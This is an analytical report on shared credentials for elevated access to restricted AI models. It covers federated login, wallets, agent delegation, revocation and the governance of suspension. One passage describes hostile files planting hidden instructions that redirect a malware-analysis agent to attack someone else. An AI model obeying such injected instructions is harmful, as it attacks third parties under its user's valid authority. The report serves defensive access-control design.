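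The largest difference is that model use has no unit that tracks danger. Tablets from different distributors are interchangeable, so DEA can add up five orders of 4,000 and compare the total of 20,000 with the local population or the number of prescriptions. With models, a tester might send Claude a hundred thousand harmless requests in a week of code review, while an attacker finds a flaw with one company's model and writes the exploit with another's, sending each only a few dozen requests. No volume threshold would catch the attacker, and detecting misuse split between providers would require some comparison of what the requests were for.

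Delayed reporting would also be less useful for AI access than for controlled substances. A representative of pharmacists told GAO that stopping one order would rarely make much difference to public health, and that "trends don't happen in a day". Quarterly totals can be useful against a pharmacy that has to keep buying drugs to keep selling them. But a working exploit takes only one successful session to produce and can then be copied freely, so a report three months later would mainly help investigators trace its origin.

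## How a credential would pass between providers

A drug distributor needs to recognise only one issuer, because the DEA's certification authority issues every certificate for electronic orders. An AI provider would probably need to recognise several, such as an accreditation body for testing firms, universities for their biologists and an identity vendor for independent researchers. It would have to recognise statements from organisations it had never dealt with, and check that whoever presented a statement was the person it described.

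Two standard designs would let a credential pass between providers, and both use digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the signer produced a message and that nobody has altered it since. In federated login, the user's home organisation signs a new statement at every sign-in. In the wallet design, an issuer signs a credential once, and the holder stores it and presents it to each provider.

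### Signing in through an employer

Companies that use single sign-on already have federated login. Suppose Maria Santos works for the forty-tester firm and wants to use a restricted model. Under OpenID Connect, one of the two main standards, she signs in like this:

1. Maria enters her work email address on the provider's site. The provider redirects her browser to her firm's login server, with a request that contains the provider's identifier and a nonce, a random number for use only once.
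2. The login server checks that it is dealing with Maria, for example by asking her to tap her hardware key.
3. The server sends her browser back with a short-lived code, and the provider exchanges the code directly with the server for a signed ID token. The token states who issued it, which user it describes, which provider it is for and when it expires, and it repeats the nonce.
4. The provider checks the signature with the server's public key. It also checks that the token names it as the recipient, contains the right nonce and hasn't expired, and then lets Maria in.

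Naming the recipient prevents one provider from reusing Maria's token to sign in as her at a competitor, and the nonce prevents a thief from replaying an old token. SAML, the older standard, works much the same way, but the login server usually sends its statement through the browser as an XML document.

OpenAI and Anthropic both require single sign-on for some tiers, so some vetted firms already send these statements to AI companies. But an ID token gives a provider little reason to trust the firm that issued it. Maria's employer can vouch that she works there and belongs to its red team, but it would be praising itself if it also vouched for its own competence. Someone also has to set up each connection by giving the provider the address and keys of the firm's login server. Five hundred firms and five providers would need up to 2,500 connections.

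### Finding a common authority

OpenID Federation replaces those separate arrangements with a common authority, called a trust anchor. Each participant securely gets the anchor's public key in advance. Participants also publish signed statements, which a stranger can follow up to the anchor (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *OpenID Federation 1.1*).

Imagine that the AI companies set up a trust anchor, that the anchor recognised CREST, and that CREST recognised Maria's firm. Nobody has built this, but OpenAI would then collect four statements:

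| Statement | Who signs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. About the firm's login server | The login server | Its public keys, and CREST's name as the body above it |
| 2. About the firm's login server | CREST | The same keys, and any restrictions |
| 3. About CREST | The trust anchor | CREST's public keys |
| 4. About the trust anchor | The trust anchor | Its own public keys |

OpenAI would start from the bottom of the table. It already has the anchor's key, which verifies statements 4 and 3. Statement 3 contains CREST's key, which verifies statement 2, and statement 2 contains the firm's key, which verifies statement 1. Statement 1 also lists the separate key that the server uses for login tokens, so OpenAI could check Maria's token even though it had never dealt with her employer.

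Every statement has an expiry date. In one of the standard's examples, Norway's academic login service, Feide, vouches for the university NTNU for seven days. Bodies higher in the chain can also set rules for those below them, such as which signature methods they may use or how long the chain may be.

A chain proves little beyond membership of the federation. Hedberg and colleagues largely leave out trust in the everyday sense, which people base on a track record or a security certification. However, the standard allows such evidence to be included as trust marks, which are signed statements that an organisation meets a defined set of requirements. CREST could issue its accreditation as a trust mark, and a provider's software could verify it without a reviewer opening a link. The anchor publishes a list of who may issue each kind of mark. If the list for a mark is empty, anyone may issue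 that mark, so a careless administrator could make an accreditation worthless.

### Presenting a credential from a wallet

A wallet is software that stores credentials and the keys that go with them. It can run on the holder's own device or on a remote server, according to Terbu, Lodderstedt and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID for Verifiable Presentations 1.0*. To get a credential, Maria's wallet would create a pair of keys and send the public one to the issuer. The issuer would vet her and sign a credential that contained both the facts it had checked and her public key. She could then present it to any provider that trusted the issuer:

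1. The provider asks for particular claims and sends a nonce. If Maria is working on a laptop and her wallet is on her phone, the laptop shows a QR code for her to scan.
2. The wallet confirms that Maria is the one using it and asks whether she agrees to share those claims.
3. The wallet sends the credential with the claims she has agreed to share. It also signs the nonce, the provider's identifier and a fingerprint of the credential with her private key.
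4. The provider checks the issuer's signature, then Maria's, then the claims themselves.

Maria's signature in step 3 provides the holder binding, because a thief who copied the credential file couldn't produce that signature without her private key. BMI's *Implementer guide*, the German interior ministry's instructions for accepting identity data from digital wallets, requires checking the holder binding even when the credential itself is valid.

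Terbu and colleagues also allow weaker kinds of binding. A mobile driving licence can rely on the holder's portrait, and a diploma can rely on a name and date of birth that match another credential. This suits diplomas, which have to outlast several phones. A private key on a physical device would be much safer for elevated access, because the user is usually in another city and an impostor could do more harm.

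Selective disclosure lets Maria show some claims and hide others without breaking the issuer's signature. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, define a format called SD-JWT that does this with a hash function, which turns data into a short digest that nobody can feasibly reverse. For each claim that Maria may want to hide, the issuer computes

digest = hash(salt, claim name, claim value)

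and signs the digests in place of the claims. To reveal a claim, the wallet sends its salt, name and value. The provider recomputes the digest and looks for it among those the issuer signed. The salt is a random value that prevents guessing. Without it, a provider could hash the name of every country in the world until one matched the hidden digest for nationality.

Selective disclosure could have been useful in June, because a credential could include the holder's nationality but keep it hidden until a government order made it relevant. But it can only hide information that the provider is willing to go without. Anthropic would have the same reasons for asking which organisation it is dealing with if the credential were held in a wallet.

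### Which design suits which user

| | Federated login | Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer uptime | The home organisation's server must work at every sign-in | The issuer must be online to issue the credential and publish whether it is still valid |
| Privacy | The home organisation learns which providers the user visits, and when | The issuer needn't learn where the holder presents the credential |
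| Organisational accounts | Builds on single sign-on, and employees who leave lose access when the employer closes their account | Each employee who presents a credential needs a wallet, and someone must cancel it when they leave |
| Automated agents | Normally expects a person at a browser | The holder's key could authorise an agent's key, under a draft extension |

A login server's uptime matters most during an attack. If criminals encrypt a hospital's login server, its security team needs help with malware analysis that day. Under federated login, the team can't start a new session with any AI provider until the server works again. A credential in a wallet on an analyst's phone would still work, as long as the provider could check that it was still valid.

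The privacy difference depends on who runs the login server. An employer that ran it could see which AI tools its staff use, and many employers would insist on that. But if one identity vendor handled sign-in for every independent researcher, it would have a record of which rival models each researcher used and how often. A wallet would avoid creating that record, though two providers could still compare credentials and recognise the same holder.

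For companies, the employer's login is a much better way to detect that somebody has left. With a wallet, a tester who resigned on Friday would still have a working credential on Monday unless the firm had told the issuer. Wallets suit people such as the computational biologist without an institution, who has no employer to vouch for her at each login.

A provider could also combine the two designs. An administrator at Maria's firm could present the firm's credential from a company wallet when applying for access and again at each renewal, while the testers signed in daily through the firm's own server. The facts checked in vetting change slowly, so a provider doesn't need to see them at every login.

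### The state of the standards

Most of the specifications for both designs are now final:

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SAML 2.0 | Federated login | Standard since 2005 |
| OpenID Connect | Federated login | Final, and an international ISO/IEC standard since 2024 |
| OpenID Federation 1.1 | Chains of signed statements | Final since May 2026 |
| W3C Verifiable Credentials 2.0 | A common structure for credentials | W3C standard since May 2025; version 2.1 is in draft |
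| SD-JWT | Selective disclosure | Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force since November 2025 |
| SD-JWT VC | Complete credentials built on SD-JWT | Still a draft in April 2026 |
| OpenID for Verifiable Presentations 1.0 (OpenID4VP) | Presenting a credential | Final since July 2025 |

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published seven specifications together as Verifiable Credentials 2.0, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. OpenID Federation was finished more recently, although its version 1.1 only separates the general trust functions in version 1.0 from those specific to OpenID Connect. The OpenID Foundation reported that on 13 February 2026, developers in Amsterdam tested nine implementations of OpenID Federation together.

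Final standards don't guarantee that two companies can exchange credentials. Terbu and colleagues describe OpenID4VP as a framework whose users must still agree on a profile, which sets the formats and options they will support. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID4VC High Assurance Interoperability Profile 1.0* (2025) makes many of those choices for users with strict security needs, such as governments building European digital identity wallets. Developers have been able to certify their own software against it since February 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenID Foundation launching self-certification program for 3 specs in Feb 2026*. AI providers could adopt that profile, but no standard contains a claim for "authorised to develop exploits", so they would still have to define the claims themselves.

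### University logins

Universities have used federated login across borders for years. eduGAIN connects national academic federations, so a biologist in Helsinki can log in to a service in California with her Finnish university password. Each national federation admits its own members and publishes a signed list of their servers and keys. eduGAIN combines the lists, so the service in California can find the Finnish server's key without a contract with the university.

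eduGAIN runs mainly on SAML. OpenID Federation began in 2016 as an attempt to bring eduGAIN to OpenID Connect, according to Musings on Digital Identity's *The Journey to OpenID Federation 1.0 is Complete* (2026), and *OpenID Federation in the wild*, a site run by developers of the software, describes the academic network as adding the new standard alongside the old one.

The service still decides whom to admit and what they may do, based on what the university discloses about the user. This works well for a journal that only needs to know whether someone belongs to a subscribing university, but less well when the service has to interpret a job title. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) warns that "faculty" can mean someone who does research at one institution and someone who works with students at another. An AI provider that opened a virology model to "faculty" would admit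 people with very different roles, depending on the university.

### Visas for genomic data

Genomic research has a system closer to a shared credential. Many data stores hold human genomes that only approved researchers may use, and a data access committee decides which projects can use each dataset. According to Internet2's *CIO Perspectives On Federated Cybersecurity* (2023), researchers used to need a separate account at each data store run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had to sign in repeatedly, while copies of the committees' decisions were stored across disconnected systems.

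In 2019, GA4GH approved a standard called the Passport, which lets researchers carry those decisions with them. A Passport is a bundle of signed statements called visas. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (Voisin, Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes five types of visa, which record a researcher's role at an institution, recognised status as a researcher, acceptance of terms, permission to use particular datasets, and other accounts.

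NIH issues Passports through its Researcher Auth Service (RAS). A researcher who wants to analyse a protected dataset goes through roughly these steps:

1. She submits her project to the dataset's access committee. The committee checks who she is and whether the project falls within the permitted uses, and she and her institution agree to the terms.
2. She opens a computing platform that holds the data. The platform redirects her to RAS, which in turn redirects her to an organisation that can identify her, such as her university.
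3. RAS checks how strongly that organisation has verified her. Controlled data requires NIST's identity level 2 or an academic equivalent. If she falls short, RAS asks her to complete a stronger check.
4. RAS collects her approvals, signs them as a visa and sends the Passport to the platform.
5. The platform verifies the Passport and opens only the datasets it lists.

RAS can reuse some identity checks. According to NIH's *Researcher Auth Service (RAS) Project Service Offerings*, if the commercial vendor ID.me has already verified someone at level 2 for another organisation, that person only has to consent to share the result. AI companies could reuse Persona's checks in the same way.

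NIH states that RAS never approves access to data. The repository or its committee makes that decision. According to Terra's *RAS Integration for AnVIL Data* (2026), Terra hosts genomic data from NIH's AnVIL programme and enforces the access rules itself. In March 2026, Terra moved to RAS from a system of permission files that it called brittle and error-prone.

The platform also decides whether to believe a visa. Under GA4GH's rules, it must have grounds to trust the organisation that made the statement, the body that signed it and the service that delivered it. It can set its own limit on the age of an approval, and grants access only if

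now + requested duration < the earlier of (visa expiry, approval date + maximum age)

In GA4GH's own example, a committee approved a dataset on 8 February 2019, and the researcher's visa was valid from 26 January to 8 February 2020. A platform that accepted approvals up to six months old would refuse this visa on its first day, while a platform with no limit on the age of approvals would accept it.

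A credential for elevated access could copy two other features of the Passport standard. Each visa can record who vouched for the claim: the researcher, a colleague, a computer system, an official who can bind the institution, or an access committee. A provider could then tell whether a firm vouched for itself or an outsider checked the claim. A visa can also depend on another visa. In the same example, permission to use the dataset is valid only alongside proof that the researcher is still on the faculty at Stanford's medical school, so it lapses if she leaves and her role visa ends.

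The dataset visas are a limited precedent for rival AI companies, though, because one committee decides about one dataset and the platforms that hold copies enforce its decision. This is much like Amazon, Google and Microsoft honouring Anthropic's approval for Anthropic's own model. A committee for a different dataset makes its own decision about the same researcher. NIH also forbids other services from repackaging its visas into their own Passports.

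The visa for researcher status is a better comparison. An official at the researcher's institution vouches that she meets a published definition of a genuine researcher, and any repository may rely on that. With a second visa showing that she accepts the ethical terms, she can access the less sensitive data in GA4GH's registered tier, such as detailed summaries. For the most sensitive data, a committee must still review her project. Genomics repositories therefore share the judgement about the person but judge the project locally, much as would happen with biology models under NTI's framework.

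### The KYR-Bio prototype

*Know Your Researcher Bio* (Chew, 2026) applied the wallet design to risky biology. Chew, at Cornell University, built the prototype, KYR-Bio, during a hackathon from 24 to 26 April 2026. Three mock services accept its credential: a portal for biology AI tools, a shop that sells synthetic DNA, and a control page for a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory.

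An applicant states her identity, organisation, intended use and the permissions she wants. She also supplies evidence and answers interview questions. Software helps her draft the application and prepares a brief for a human reviewer, who makes the decision. The reviewer assigns one of three trust levels and approves some or all of the permissions. The issuer then signs a credential and links it to the applicant's key, and she stores the credential in her browser wallet.

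When she visits a service, it sends her a fresh challenge tied to that service, the permission she is requesting, her credential and the context of the request. Her answer to the DNA shop's challenge is therefore useless at the synthesiser. The service then makes eight checks in a fixed order:

1. Is the request complete and in the right format?
2. Is the signature on the credential valid?
3. Is the issuer on the list of trusted issuers?
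4. Does the issuer have a record of this credential?
5. Does an up-to-date status list show that the credential is still active?
6. Is today's date within the credential's period of validity?
7. Has the holder answered this particular challenge with the right key?
8. Did the reviewer approve the permission she is requesting?

The service refuses the request if she fails any check. If she passes, it applies its own policy, which can allow the request, refuse it or send it to a human reviewer. The DNA shop, for example, sends an order to a human reviewer if it arrives without a screening result for dangerous sequences. KYR-Bio is an example of shared review because Chew keeps the issuer's findings separate from the provider's decision.

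Finally, the service writes an audit record with the time, the service, the permission requested, the decision and the reasons for it. It includes only the last six characters of the credential's identifier and leaves out prompts, DNA sequences and the applicant's file. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so if someone altered an old entry, the hashes after it would no longer match.

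Chew tested the prototype entirely on invented data, and it passed every test:

- It sent eight imaginary applicants to the expected outcome. They included an independent researcher, a laboratory in the Global South with unconventional evidence and an applicant whose claims about an employer didn't match.
- It gave the right answer in 22 verification cases. Two ended in access, sixteen in refusal and three in human review, and one combined a refusal with a warning to reviewers. Among the refusals were a revoked credential, the wrong holder and a reused challenge.
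- The drafting software behaved as intended in 18 cases, for example by refusing to invent evidence or estimate an applicant's chances.
- A scan of 36 audit events found no forbidden content.

These results show that the code follows the rules Chew wrote for it. Chew acknowledges that they don't show whether reviewers would judge real applicants correctly or whether a determined attacker could get through. The main tests used a simulated proof of the holder's key. The software has a path for real passkeys, but Chew hadn't tested it end to end. Revocation worked only within the demonstration. The credential followed the W3C and OpenID formats, but the prototype hadn't exchanged one with anyone else's software.

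For the fourth check, KYR-Bio looks up the credential in the issuer's own local records, which an outside company couldn't do. Chew would replace this lookup with published information about the issuer and a separate status service. The prototype also assumes a single issuer and doesn't settle who should have the authority to issue credentials, how applicants could appeal or what happens when countries' rules conflict. Chew describes these as governance problems that cryptography can't solve.

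KYR-Bio's strong privacy protection may be its biggest obstacle. A service receives a pseudonym, a trust level and a broad permission such as "trusted access to biology AI", but not the research purpose. A provider that wanted to monitor outputs as Feldman and colleagues propose would have to ask the researcher for her purpose again. It also couldn't check a pseudonym against a sanctions list, so it would have to trust that the issuer had checked the researcher.

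### API keys and software agents

Much security work is automated. A firm's scanner may send thousands of requests overnight, and an AI agent may work for hours after its user has gone home. Nobody is there to tap a hardware key, and if the program acting for Maria uses a secret that anyone could copy, a careful check on her protects little.

An API key is such a secret. Anthropic is phasing these keys out of its cyber programme and recommends replacing them with Workload Identity Federation, a form of federated login for programs. The cloud platform that runs a program signs a short-lived statement identifying the program. The program then exchanges the statement for temporary access to the model, which a thief could use only until it expires.

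Workload Identity Federation connects a program to a firm, but it doesn't necessarily identify a person. Anthropic's console grants elevated access to a workspace, and the firm decides which people and programs may use it. If forty testers share one scanner, Anthropic may know that the firm's scanner sent a request without knowing who started it. Investigators could learn that only from the firm's logs, and they would have to rely on the firm to keep those logs honestly.

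Oliver (2026), in *Delegate SD-JWT*, proposed a way to connect the program to a person. Oliver, who works at Google, used the example of a shopping agent that must prove to a merchant that its owner authorised a purchase. For a penetration test it could work like this:

1. The agent creates its own pair of keys.
2. Maria's wallet signs a statement that contains the agent's public key and the limits of its task, such as one client's network until six o'clock that evening.
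3. The agent sends the provider Maria's credential, her signed statement and its own signature on the provider's nonce.
4. The provider verifies the credential with the issuer's key, the statement with Maria's key and the nonce with the agent's key.

Maria's private key never leaves her device. The agent can pass part of its task to another agent by signing a further statement. The provider would have to enforce the limits at every link in the chain, including any the issuer set on delegation. It should also require the agent's own signature, which Oliver makes optional. Without that signature, the last statement in the chain would be as easy to steal and reuse as an API key.

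Cancelling a delegation is harder than granting one. An issuer can publish a list of withdrawn credentials, but Maria has no easy way to tell every provider that she has cancelled an agent's delegation. Oliver's main solution is to make delegations short-lived and narrow in scope. The proposal is one engineer's draft from April 2026, which was due to lapse on 23 October unless renewed, so providers can't yet treat it as a standard.

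Even a perfect chain of signatures proves only that Maria authorised the agent, not that she wanted what it did next. An agent that analyses malware regularly reads hostile files, and one of them may contain hidden instructions that redirect it to attack somebody else. Every signature would still be valid, and the provider's log would lead to Maria. Recording the agent's key and the limits she had set would at least let an investigator see that the request exceeded them.

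## Withdrawing a credential everywhere

An agent's delegation can end at six o'clock because its task has a deadline, but most reasons for withdrawing Maria's own credential come up without warning. She might resign, lose her hardware key or break one company's rules, and whoever finds out first may have no connection with the other providers that accept the credential.

| Event | Who knows first | Which providers should act | How fast |
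|---|---|---|---|
| Job change | The employer | All that admitted her as its employee | The same day |
| Lapsed licence or accreditation | The accrediting body | Those that relied on it | After a chance to renew |
| Stolen key | The holder, or a provider that notices odd use | All | Immediately |
| Policy breach at one provider | That provider | That provider, and any other whose rules the conduct would also break | Depends on the harm |
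| Government order | The government and whoever receives the order | Those the order binds | By the order's deadline |

If Maria resigns, the claim that she works for the firm becomes false at every provider. Her identity and certifications are still valid, so a new employer could vouch for her without anyone checking her passport again. A lapsed accreditation matters to fewer providers. A testing firm that lost its CREST listing could still qualify at Anthropic with a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, but a provider that had relied on CREST alone would have to reassess the firm.

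A stolen key is an emergency everywhere, but it isn't a mark against Maria. Longley, Sporny and Steele (2025), in *Bitstring Status List v1.0*, make a similar point about university degrees: an issuer may have to revoke a digital diploma because someone has compromised the method used to sign it, and the graduate still has the degree. Maria's issuer should cancel her credential at once, then confirm who she is and sign a new one for a new key. (If a thief took the issuer's own signing key, every credential it had signed would be in doubt.)

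Policy breaches are harder to handle because each provider has its own policies. OpenAI has no reason to react if a firm exceeds Anthropic's limit on users, but it would want to know if that firm had used Claude to break into a hospital.

A government order should affect only the companies it binds. The June directive named two of Anthropic's models. If an issuer had responded by revoking the credentials of every foreign tester, those testers would have lost access to OpenAI's models too, which the directive didn't require.

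### Expiry, lists, queries and alerts

Expiry is the simplest way to end access. A provider's software refuses a credential after the date the issuer wrote into it, even if nobody has noticed a problem. But the holder has to renew the credential, and frequent renewal is tolerable only if software handles it and the issuer doesn't repeat the whole vetting each time.

To end access sooner, an issuer can publish a signed list of withdrawn credentials for providers to download, or run a service that providers query about one credential at a time. Live queries give more current answers, but they also let the issuer see which provider each holder is using and when. Wallets were supposed to avoid creating that record.

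The W3C's Bitstring Status List is a compact kind of published list, and it works like this:

1. When the issuer signs Maria's credential, it includes the address of a list and a randomly chosen position in that list, say 94,567.
2. The list is a string of at least 131,072 bits, with one bit for each credential. A 0 means the credential is in good standing.
3. To withdraw the credential, the issuer changes bit 94,567 to 1, then compresses, signs and republishes the list.
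4. A provider downloads the whole list, checks the signature and reads bit 94,567.

The provider downloads everyone's status together, so the issuer can't tell whose status the provider wanted. The full list takes up 16 kilobytes and compresses to a few hundred bytes when the issuer has withdrawn only a handful of credentials. The privacy is weaker for a small group. If an issuer had vetted a few hundred security firms, each firm would be hidden among only those few hundred.

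Longley and colleagues distinguish suspension, which the issuer can reverse, from revocation, which it can't. They also let one body issue credentials and another maintain the list, for legal, institutional, political or other reasons. Once a provider knows Maria's position in the list, it can keep checking her status without asking her. This is useful when a customer has left an agent running overnight, but the standard treats it as a privacy risk and suggests reissuing credentials every few months with new positions.

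A list helps only when the provider checks it. API Evangelist, a website about programming interfaces, gives the example of a login token valid for an hour and a user whose employer fires them after forty minutes. OpenID Connect has no way to alert the provider during the remaining twenty minutes. The OpenID Foundation (2025) finalised three specifications that September to fill this gap, and named Apple, IBM and Okta among the companies that had already adopted them. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one organisation sends signed security alerts to another, and the other two define the alerts.

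*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines most of the alerts an AI provider would need. One is for a cancelled session, and another is for a credential that someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted. The listed credential types include wallet credentials. A third is for a change in a person's or device's risk level to low, medium or high. The sender can include when the event happened, whether a person or an automated policy triggered it, and separate explanations for administrators and the user.

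The second set of alerts, called RISC, covers accounts. *OpenID RISC Profile Specification 1.0* (Scurtescu, Backman and colleagues, 2025) includes messages for reporting that an account is disabled or enabled again, or that someone has compromised a credential. It also lets users opt out of alerts about them, after a delay so that a hijacker can't opt out immediately. A scheme for elevated access would probably have to drop that option, or treat opting out as leaving the scheme.

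Alerts can fail without anyone noticing, because withdrawals are rare and a month of silence could mean either that nothing has happened or that the connection has broken. The framework (OpenID Foundation, 2025) lets the receiver request a test message to check the connection, but it also lets the sender transmit some, all or none of the events about a given person. A sender that pauses the connection may not keep every alert. *OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0*, a draft by Tulshibagwale and Deshpande (2024), requires the sender only to disclose how many alerts it keeps, or for how long. Providers would therefore still need the status list as the definitive record, and could use alerts to act before their next download.

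### The web's experience with revocation

Websites have used all of these methods, except the push alerts, on an enormous scale. A site proves its identity to a browser with a certificate that ties its name to a public key. If someone steals the matching private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate. For years, browsers checked each certificate with the issuer through a live query called OCSP.

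When a browser got no answer, it could refuse the certificate (failing closed) or accept it (failing open). Almost every browser failed open. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome, explained why in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Hotel Wi-Fi login pages often block the query, and if browsers failed closed, an attacker could take down thousands of websites by knocking one status server offline.

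Langley nonetheless thought failing open was useless. On the same blog, ImperialViolet (2012), Langley had compared checks that fail open to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker with a stolen key usually has to control the victim's network connection to impersonate a website, and can then block the status query as well.

*Certificate lifetimes* (Markham, 2017) quotes an exchange in which Kirk Hall objected that if 10% of queries got no answer, the other 90% would still warn users about revoked certificates, which would be a great improvement. That would be true if the failures were random, but on the web they mostly aren't in the cases that matter, because the attacker causes them.

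For AI access, Hall's argument is much stronger. The status check runs between the provider's server and the issuer's, so a thief with Maria's key can't block it without taking the status service down for everybody. Langley made the same exception for software signatures, where the attacker can send someone a malicious program but usually can't interfere with their network. So even a provider that failed open would stop most thieves.

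Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of web certificates, stopped answering live queries in August 2025. In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Aas (2025) gave privacy as the main reason, since each query revealed which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting. The service also had to handle about 340 billion queries a month. Five AI providers that each downloaded a status list every five minutes would together make about 43,000 requests a month, so volume would hardly be a problem.

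Published lists have worked better. Firefox keeps a compressed record of every revoked certificate on the user's own computer, which Mozilla, the browser's maker, says takes 300 kilobytes of updates a day. Other browsers had stored only a small fraction of revocations, and their makers had to guess which ones mattered. This is good evidence that revocation can work when the checker already holds the complete list, as an AI provider easily could.

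Even a complete list contains only what issuers put on it. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, has always required issuers to revoke certificates within 24 hours in certain circumstances. Wilson (2025), in *Voting Period Begins*, concedes that issuers don't consistently do this, even when everyone knows which certificates are affected. Revocation is even less reliable after routine changes, because nobody treats them as emergencies. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined 675,000 certificates that had outlived the domain names they certified. Someone else had since registered about 33,000 of those names, so an old certificate could still authenticate a name that now had a different owner. The same kind of problem arises when a tester's credential remains valid after the tester's job ends.

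Browser makers and certificate issuers have responded by making certificates expire sooner. *Ballot SC063v4* (CA/Browser Forum, 2023) made live queries optional, required issuers to update their revocation lists within 24 hours of a revocation, and exempted short-lived certificates from revocation. Since March 2026, "short-lived" has meant seven days at most. Wilson's later ballot proposed cutting the maximum life of ordinary certificates in steps, from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) reports that it passed with 25 issuers in favour and none against.

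Wilson's ballot also sets separate limits on how long a certificate lasts and how long an issuer may rely on the checks behind it. By the end of the schedule, an issuer may reuse a domain-control check for only 10 days, but may reuse its other checks, such as those on the organisation's identity, for 398 days. A credential for elevated access could follow the same pattern, with full vetting once a year and a new signed credential every week. The issuer would withdraw access by not renewing the credential.

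Short-lived credentials require automated renewal. Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* announced certificates that last 160 hours. Let's Encrypt kept them optional because many customers still can't easily renew that often. A small testing firm that renewed by hand would eventually forget and lose access in the middle of a job.

### When the status service is down

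Chew's KYR-Bio prototype treats a status list as stale after five minutes and refuses the request if it can't fetch a new one. A service like this that was available 99.9% of the time would still be down for almost nine hours a year, and since every provider would rely on the same list, holders would be locked out of all the models at once. Website owners faced a similar choice when they could opt in to a stricter check that relied on the certificate issuer's status server. Helme, in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*, recalls that few wanted their site's availability to depend on a server they didn't control.

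The risk is easier to manage with a list than with live queries. The issuer signs the list, so anyone can host a copy without being able to alter it, and providers could fetch it from several independent networks. Providers could also set different rules for different work. Exploit development can usually be delayed by an hour, so it makes sense to refuse access for it when a credential's status can't be checked. A hospital analysing malware during an attack needs access immediately, so a provider might rely on a list up to a day old for defensive customers it already knows. An attacker with a stolen defensive credential could exploit that by taking the status service offline, but would gain at most a day of the less dangerous access.

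### How long a withdrawn holder keeps access

A fresh status list doesn't help if the provider has already handed out a permission that lasts longer. The time for which someone keeps access after they should have lost it is roughly

exposure = detection + decision + publication + longest-lived cached permission

A cached permission is anything the provider keeps honouring without checking the credential again. Suppose a thief copies the secrets on Maria's laptop. She notices after four hours, the issuer takes an hour to decide, and publishing the new list takes ten minutes.

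| Longest-lived cached permission | Its maximum life | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the status list | 5 minutes | 5 hours 15 minutes |
| Signed-in session | 1 hour | 6 hours 10 minutes |
| API key | 7 days | 7 days 5 hours 10 minutes |

In the last row, the key accounts for 97% of the exposure. Even if Maria, the issuer and the publisher had all reacted instantly, the thief would still have had up to a week of access. Shortening the status cache from five minutes to one would shorten the exposure by four minutes out of more than ten thousand.

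A stolen key works for at most seven days, and for three and a half days on average if the thief copies it at a random point in its life. But someone could add an hour and five minutes to the week by chaining permissions, opening a session in the last seconds before the old status list went stale and creating a new key just before the session ended.

AI providers can do much more about this than browsers can, because every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers. If a provider records which credential each session and key came from, it can disable all of a credential's sessions and keys as soon as the credential's status changes. Doing so reduces the exposure in the last row to that in the first. The issuer can't disable them because it doesn't know which keys exist. A shared scheme would therefore need a rule that no session or key may stay valid longer than its credential,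 and a way to test whether members comply.

Anthropic is already phasing out API keys, the worst case for withdrawal, in its own programme. A shared credential would not be withdrawn everywhere until the slowest provider that accepted it had acted, so one provider with long-lived keys would undo much of the benefit of faster withdrawal by the others.

When someone changes jobs, detecting the change can take longer than every other step in withdrawing their credential. If Maria's firm sent the issuer a staff list once a month, she could keep a working credential for 30 days after resigning, and a seven-day key would add only a week to that. Alerts and status lists can't help until somebody reports the change. A credential that expired weekly would help somewhat if the firm had to confirm at each renewal that she still worked there, but not if software renewed it automatically without that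 confirmation.

### Who may suspend, and on what evidence

The current programmes leave withdrawal largely to the provider. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Under its terms for trusted access, OpenAI can also take the milder step of making continued use conditional on extra requirements or limits. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found in spring 2026 that OpenAI's usage policies offered users only the possibility of an appeal, and that the clause set no deadline or standard of review.

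Even a successful appeal may not restore access. In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user described appealing a ban in 2026 and being told that the ban was a mistake and that access would return. The user said it never did. This is one person's unconfirmed account, and it doesn't show how common such failures are. But an error like this would do far more harm if four other companies had copied the original ban.

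A shared scheme would have to divide the power to withdraw. Each provider should keep the right to stop serving anyone on its own models, because it bears the consequences. Only the issuer, or a separate body that maintains the shared status list, should be able to change that list, and only for reasons connected with what the credential certifies. A separate body would be better for contested cases, because an issuer that depends on application fees may not want to revoke its customers' credentials, and one that has just made an embarrassing mistake may revoke too many.

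The longer a holder will be locked out, the stronger the evidence should have to be. A credible report of a stolen key is enough to suspend a credential for a few hours, but permanent revocation should require proof, and the holder should have a chance to answer it first. The DEA roughly follows this division, with immediate suspensions and slower hearings. If only the rules have changed, there is usually time to give the holder long notice, as there was for the chip plants in China.

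Attackers could also abuse quick suspension. Criminals could slow a hospital's response by falsely reporting its analysts' keys as stolen on the day of the attack. To guard against this, the issuer could phone a number already on file before suspending a credential. It could also let each holder register a second hardware key in advance, so that an analyst could prove their identity within minutes.

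Holders also need to know why they have lost access. CAEP has a separate message for the user, so an issuer could give the holder a plain reason while keeping investigative details for administrators. The status list is a poor place for reasons. Longley and colleagues allow coded messages there, but warn that a phishing gang could watch them and contact a holder at just the right moment. Chew says any real deployment would also need appeals, training for reviewers and regular audits of whether decisions fall harder on some groups.

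### Whether one provider's ban should spread

The best reason to spread bans automatically is speed. A group banned by one company on a Friday night could be using another's model ten minutes later. If each provider had to review a warning before acting, the group might keep its access all weekend. Automatic bans would also remove the temptation to keep a profitable customer whom a rival had rejected.

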